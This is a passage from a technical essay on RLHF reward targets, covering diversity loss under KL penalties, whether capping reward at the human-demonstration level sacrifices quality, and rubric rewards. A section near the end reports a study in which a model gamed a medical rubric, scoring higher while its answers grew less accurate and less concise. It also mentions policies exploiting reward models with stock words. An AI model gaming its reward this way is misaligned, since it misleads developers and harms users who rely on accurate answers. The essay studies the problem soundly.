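Preference data can also reduce diversity. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier research showing that RLHF with a single reward can lead a model to produce the majority's preferred responses almost exclusively. The exact solution for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how this happens.

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer summary A to summary B, and the reference model writes both equally often. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's reward is only 0.41 higher than B's. At β = 0.05, maximising reward makes A about 3,300 times as likely as B. At β = 1, A would be 1.5 times as likely, which matches the annotators' 60:40 split.

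Annotators might also favour the more familiar-sounding of two equally good summaries. As an illustration, suppose that the reference model writes one wording four times as often as another, and that the score includes a small familiarity bonus, equal to 0.1 times the log-probability under the reference model. The familiar wording would win only 53% of comparisons, but at β = 0.05 the best policy would use it 64 times as often as the other. Researchers could measure such a bonus by asking people to compare equally good answers that differ in how likely the reference model is to write them.

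In this situation, a reward target could preserve diversity. If summary A were the demonstration, RCfD with the same KL penalty would make A about 27 times as likely as B, instead of 3,300 times. If the demonstration's score were halfway between those of A and B, the two would remain equally likely. But Rita and colleagues ran RCfD without a KL penalty, and the ideal policy would then never write B if A were the demonstration.

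The same preference data can produce text with very different levels of diversity, depending on the objective and the penalty. Lowering the target helps most when it stops a slight preference for one answer from making the model give that answer almost every time.

### Objectives that reward variety

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the usual objective can have a narrow distribution as its best solution, regardless of the training algorithm. For instance, if two correct solutions earn the same reward and the reference model uses one of them 100 times as often, the best policy keeps that ratio, as it does under a hard reward ceiling. A ceiling can thus preserve the reference model's diversity among good answers, but it can't correct an existing imbalance.

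The MARA method rescales rewards so that the best policy gives substantial probability to every group of high-reward answers. It reportedly improves quality and diversity for language models and for models that generate chemical structures.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes inverse probability scaling, which divides an outcome's reward by its probability. Without a KL penalty, the best policy then produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards, so rewards of 6 and 4 give shares of 60% and 40%. This would be hard to apply to ordinary preference scores, because they include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, which would change the shares.

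A model may also be unable to represent the ideal mixture of answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why a weak KL penalty favours a narrow policy in that case. Suppose a varied policy is right 95% of the time at a KL divergence of 1 nat, and a narrow one is right 99% of the time at 5 nats. Maximising accuracy minus β times the divergence favours the narrow policy whenever β is below 0.01.

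A lower target would help here if training also minimised KL divergence. If the required accuracy were 95%, both policies would meet it, and training would favour the varied one because it is closer to the reference model. Constrained RLHF works this way, but RCfD without a KL penalty doesn't.

*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) goes further by making entropy the objective and quality a constraint. The method, QEMPO, beat RLHF on diversity and quality in every setting the researchers tested on MT-Bench. A variant with a KL term was also more diverse than RLHF in every setting, but its quality was slightly lower on the Llama models. These results are probably the best current evidence that a model can become more diverse without losing quality, although the researchers were testing their own method.

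Developers can also reward differences between answers directly. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, gave each correct solution a bonus for how little its wording or equations overlapped with other solutions to the same problem. Their method, DIVER, outperformed GRPO by 3.2 points on tests outside mathematics. Its largest gain was on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, where the chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts rose by 6.7 points. The bonus applies only to correct solutions, so the model can't earn it with answers that are varied but wrong. Open-ended writing has no such test of correctness, and a bonus based on wording could encourage more ways of saying the same thing.

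### Isolating the effect of the reward level

The reward level clearly affects naturalness when maximising reward leads to loops or nonsense, but its effect on diversity is much less certain. In Olmo 3, SFT caused most of the loss of diversity, and DPO caused much of the rest in the Instruct models. Kirk and colleagues found a large drop in diversity after reward-based training, but they didn't separate the effect of the reward level from that of the objective that produced it.

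An experiment could separate them with two comparisons, using the same SFT model, reward model, prompts and algorithm throughout. The first would change only the target. The policy would train on

−[ r(x, y) − r(x, y_d) − m ]²

with m set to −1, 0, 1 and 2, so that it aimed below, at or above the demonstration's score. The second would hold the average reward at the demonstrations' level but reach it in different ways, such as RCfD, maximisation with a KL penalty, and maximisation stopped early. If the level determines diversity, the first comparison should show a clear trend and the second should show little difference.

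Each policy would need several training runs, because chance can affect which answers remain after training. The researchers would measure diversity within and across prompts, counting only answers that people judged to be good, and ask people to rate naturalness separately. They would also need to control for length. Repeating the experiment with narrower and broader SFT data would show how much the reward level matters compared with the demonstrations.

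Rita and colleagues' summary models could provide a first estimate without further training, since their average rewards ranged from 3.92 with a KL penalty to 5.64 without one, with RCfD in between. Their paper lacks diversity scores, but these could be calculated by sampling 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from each model.

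## Does stopping at the human level give up quality?

Setting the target at the demonstration's score does not reward a policy for writing better answers than people did, although developers use RLHF partly to get such answers. How much quality is lost depends on how good the demonstrations are, and on whether higher rewards still indicate better answers above the demonstrations' score.

### The summary experiment

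Rita and colleagues started from Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained to follow instructions. They scored its summaries of Reddit posts with a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, trained on several sets of human comparisons. The judge model from the movie-review experiment then answered yes-or-no questions about each summary. The last three columns show the share of "yes" answers.

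| Method | Reward | Tokens | Good summary | Accurate | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.14 | 40 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Alpaca before training | 0.45 | 115 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| SFT | 0.03 | 44 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| SFT then DPO | 3.84 | 128 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Maximisation, no penalty | 5.64 | 95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Maximisation, β = 0.12 | 3.92 | 136 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
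| RCfD | 4.17 | 138 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

RCfD reached its target and did far better than SFT on the same demonstrations. It also came within 0.01 of unpenalised maximisation on all three questions, so at first sight, stopping at the human level did not reduce quality.

However, the judge's questions were too easy to reveal a loss of quality. To count as good, a summary only had to mention the main idea of the post, and the judge's instructions added "No need for details". Every policy trained on rewards scored 0.99, so the test can't show which of them wrote the best summaries. The reward model scored the unpenalised policy's summaries 1.47 points higher than RCfD's, which implies that people would prefer them about 81% of the time. The unpenalised summaries showed no sign of exploitation, and Rita and colleagues suggest this may be because the reward model was good. If so, much of the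 gap may be real quality that RCfD gave up. People could settle the question by comparing the two policies' summaries directly.

Length also counts against RCfD, whose summaries were longer than the unpenalised policy's as well as the demonstrations. In one post of about 145 words, someone newly single asked how to start dating. RCfD's summary took about 120 words and the unpenalised policy's about 60. (Adding a target for length fixed this.)

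The naturalness scores are hard to trust. The judge rated untrained Alpaca more natural than the demonstrations, although in two published samples Alpaca gave the poster advice instead of summarising the post. In their other experiments, Rita and colleagues found that the judge gave human text very low scores until they included a human example for comparison. They included no such example when asking the judge about summaries.

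The demonstrations were the winners from pairs of generated summaries, not ordinary human writing. If the quality of summaries follows a normal distribution, the better of two is on average about 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much quality a model would lose by stopping at an ordinary writer's level.

### Trained models against ordinary human answers

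*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early OpenAI paper, gives clearer evidence that stopping at the human level loses quality. Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF policy to human-written references 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a supervised model ten times larger to the references 43% of the time. A policy that stopped at the references' level would win 50% of the time, 7 percentage points more than the supervised model and 11 fewer than the RLHF policy.

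The 6.7-billion-parameter policy did better still. Its summaries were longer than the human-written references, but labelers preferred them about 65% of the time even after Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a lead of about 0.6 points. Labelers also gave 45% of this policy's summaries the top mark of 7 for overall quality, compared with 23% of the references.

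But the reference summaries are a weak standard of comparison. Reddit users wrote them to sum up their own posts, without instructions from the researchers. Reference summaries elsewhere can be even weaker. On a standard dataset of news articles, labelers preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues also said they had been unable to collect a comparable set of high-quality demonstrations, so their results don't show that RLHF beats careful human work.

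Not every policy reaches the human level. Xu and colleagues' small models lost most of their comparisons with human summaries. If a policy can't match the demonstrations, setting the target at their score doesn't give up any quality.

### Trained models against skilled writers

Skilled writers are a harder test. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The writers and models received the same instructions to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. The writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of passages without knowing who had written them.

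The trained writers strongly preferred the human passages, while general readers preferred the models' writing overall, choosing it in 50% to 62% of comparisons depending on the model. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) appears to describe the same experiment and reports that experts chose the human passage 82.7% of the time.

This disagreement matters for a reward target because a demonstration's score depends on whose choices trained the reward model. If experts prefer the human passage 82.7% of the time, a reward model trained on their choices should score it about 1.6 points above the language model's passage, so the language model would have to improve a lot to match it. A reward model trained on general readers' choices would score the two about equally, or the human passage slightly lower. With RCfD, the language model would then have almost nothing to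 learn, and might even be discouraged from writing passages that general readers liked better. Hiring expert writers is therefore of little use if the reward model was trained on the choices of people who don't share their standards.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one at a time. The experts now preferred the model's passages, with an estimated win rate of 58% for writing quality and 74% for closeness to the author's style. Among general readers, the figures were 70% and 80%. An AI detector flagged only 3% of these passages as machine-written, compared with 97% of the earlier passages. Part of the improvement seems to come from removing habits that experts disliked, such as clichés.

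The demonstrations in this experiment were the authors' own books, and the model beat passages by other writers imitating those authors. Nobody compared the model with the books, so the result doesn't show that it surpassed its demonstrations. The training also used no reward model. The experiment does show that a model can beat skilled people by learning from people who are better still, which is an argument for choosing better demonstrations. The three models date from 2024, so newer ones might do better even without fine-tuning.

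### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Even if answers better than the human demonstration exist, a policy can learn to write them only if the reward model scores them higher. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that the reward model's accuracy among the best answers, the "high-reward tail", matters far more to training than its accuracy elsewhere.

Their argument starts from the exact solution under a KL penalty. Let u again be an answer's percentile by proxy score, and let q(u) now be its percentile by true quality. If the proxy reward is u itself, the trained policy's average quality is

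Q = ∫ q(u) · exp(u/β) du / ∫ exp(u/β) du

with u running from 0 to 1. The exponential gives most of the weight to answers near the top. The KL divergence depends only on β, so errors in the ranking change what the policy gains from training but not how far it moves.

The table gives an example with β = 0.1, which results in a KL divergence of 1.3 nats. The last column shows a policy with no KL penalty that always stops exactly at the 70th percentile of proxy score.

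| Reward model's ranking | Maximisation: average true percentile | Target at the 70th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Correct throughout | 90.0 | 70 |
| Worst half in reverse order | 89.8 | 70 |
| Best half in reverse order | 59.5 | 80 |

Reversing the best half of the ranking removes most of the benefit of maximisation, while reversing the worst half has little effect because the trained policy almost never writes those answers. Compared with maximisation, stopping at the demonstrations' reward loses about 20 percentage points when the top of the ranking is right and gains about 20 when it is wrong. A developer choosing between the two methods therefore needs to know how accurate the reward model is on answers that score above the demonstrations, and its average accuracy over all answers is a poor measure of that.

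Zhang and colleagues assume that an answer's score depends only on its true quality, so two equally good summaries always score the same. Their theory therefore leaves out an important kind of error, where a policy raises the score of a weak summary without improving it, for example by adding a stock phrase.

#### Sharpening the reward at the top

Zhang and colleagues tried to improve the top of the ranking with rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria for a particular prompt. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets. GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric from the prompt alone. It then compared two strong answers from other models and added criteria based on what distinguished them. Later rounds used the two answers that scored highest under the latest rubric. In one example, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms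 tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about urgent scans to confirm the diagnosis.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with these rewards. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred its answers to those of Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size.

| Training | General prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 10.8% | 5.8% |
| SFT on a strong model's answers | 35.9% | 25.8% | 26.0% |
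| Rubric from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Rubric refined with one pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Rubric refined with one pair of great answers | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Rubric refined with four varied pairs of great answers | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

Better examples produced better rewards, and using strong answers to refine a reward worked better than copying them. In longer runs, performance peaked and then fell quickly with the early rubrics, while the most refined rubrics delayed the decline until late in training.

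The results don't show that a policy can safely go beyond its examples. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the policy with the strong models that supplied the answers. Refinement raised the rubrics' agreement with GPT-4.1 on pairs of high-quality answers from 40.3% to at most 49.2%, counting ties as errors, so even the best rubrics often failed to pick the better answer. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results.

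#### When a better score means a worse answer

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that training a model to satisfy a rubric can make its answers worse when judged without the rubric, even if the rubric's checker is accurate. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions, using existing rubrics and a checker that agreed with a panel of three leading models on about 92% of criteria. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without them.

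The trained model's answers became more complete but worse in every other respect measured. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted content, so a model could score well by adding more material.

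Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test Zhang and colleagues' refined rubrics, but the same weakness might affect those too. In Zhang and colleagues' health experiment, refinements that added penalties or prohibitions came more often from comparing good answers than from comparing great ones. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that quality under rubric rewards rises and then declines on unfamiliar data, as Gao and colleagues found with learned reward models. A more detailed reward moves the point where quality starts to decline, but a developer still has to find it.

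### Three ways to aim higher

Supporters of a target can accept that ordinary demonstrations are too low a standard and still keep some limit.

#### Use better demonstrations

Rita and colleagues suggest sampling demonstrations from a stronger model but didn't test this. Evidence that better examples help comes mostly from supervised training. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) fine-tuned a model on summaries revised in response to written human feedback. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, compared with 44% after fine-tuning on the unrevised summaries. The margins of error were about 5 points, so the difference is suggestive at best.

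In RCfD, a better demonstration helps only if the reward model scores it higher. A developer could collect several answers to each prompt and use the best as the target. People should pick the best answer, because picking by reward model score would tend to favour answers that the model scores too highly.

#### Raise the target in stages

A developer could first train the policy to match the demonstrations, then raise the target reward by half a point and check the result. If the reward model is right, people should prefer the new answers to the demonstrations 62% of the time. With 400 comparisons, the standard error would be about 2.4 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 62% from 50%. If the win rate rises as predicted, the developer can raise the target again. If it doesn't, the policy probably gained the extra half-point by exploiting the reward model, and the developer can return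 to the previous target.

This would replace RCfD's fixed stopping point with a series of tests. It would also need human judgments throughout training, which RCfD is meant to avoid.

In related work, Moskovitz and colleagues used a search that adjusted its thresholds during a single run, according to a measure of quality. Zhang and colleagues raised the standard through repeated refinement before training the policy, then maximised the reward. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the policy's own answers to adapt the rubric during training. Its tests show that raising the standard isn't enough by itself, because a judge could still give credit for a point after the researchers had deleted the text that earned it.

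#### Cap the reward only from above

The one-sided version of RCfD doesn't penalise answers that are better than the demonstrations, but it does little to make the policy write more of them. Rita and colleagues didn't test this version. Fu and colleagues tested a fixed reward ceiling, but they didn't base its level on demonstrations.

A saturating reward answers the objection better because it keeps some incentive to improve. A developer could centre PAR on the demonstration's score, for example. But PAR did little to improve the best checkpoint in Fu and colleagues' runs, so its main benefit may still be stability.

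### When a human answer is the right place to stop

For some tasks, a human answer is a reasonable upper limit on quality. If a user wants a passage in Margaret Atwood's style, nothing can be closer to that style than her own writing. A model that scores higher than her books on a measure of her style has probably exaggerated her habits. The same applies to predicting how a person would reply to a message, or to writing film reviews that could pass for real ones. Rita and colleagues' unpenalised policy outscored human reviewers by overusing words such as "beautifully" and "superbly".

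A human-level reward target has to be based on the right person's writing, though. Chakrabarty and colleagues' fine-tuned models imitated the authors better than trained writers did, so a target based on those writers' imitations would have been too low, even for a purely stylistic task.

For other tasks, a human answer is closer to a minimum standard. A reader of a summary wants the important points in few words and doesn't care whether the poster could have written it. A patient wants correct advice, including anything a hurried doctor would have missed. For such tasks, stopping at the level of the demonstrations makes sense only when the reward model can't be trusted above that level. That reason mostly disappears when a program can check the answer.

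Many answers combine both kinds of goal, so a developer could use targets for some qualities and maximise others. For medical advice, the policy might match the length and tone of doctors' answers while maximising accuracy. The measure of accuracy would have to penalise false statements as well as reward true ones, because Mahmoud and colleagues' model met more of its criteria while its answers became less accurate.
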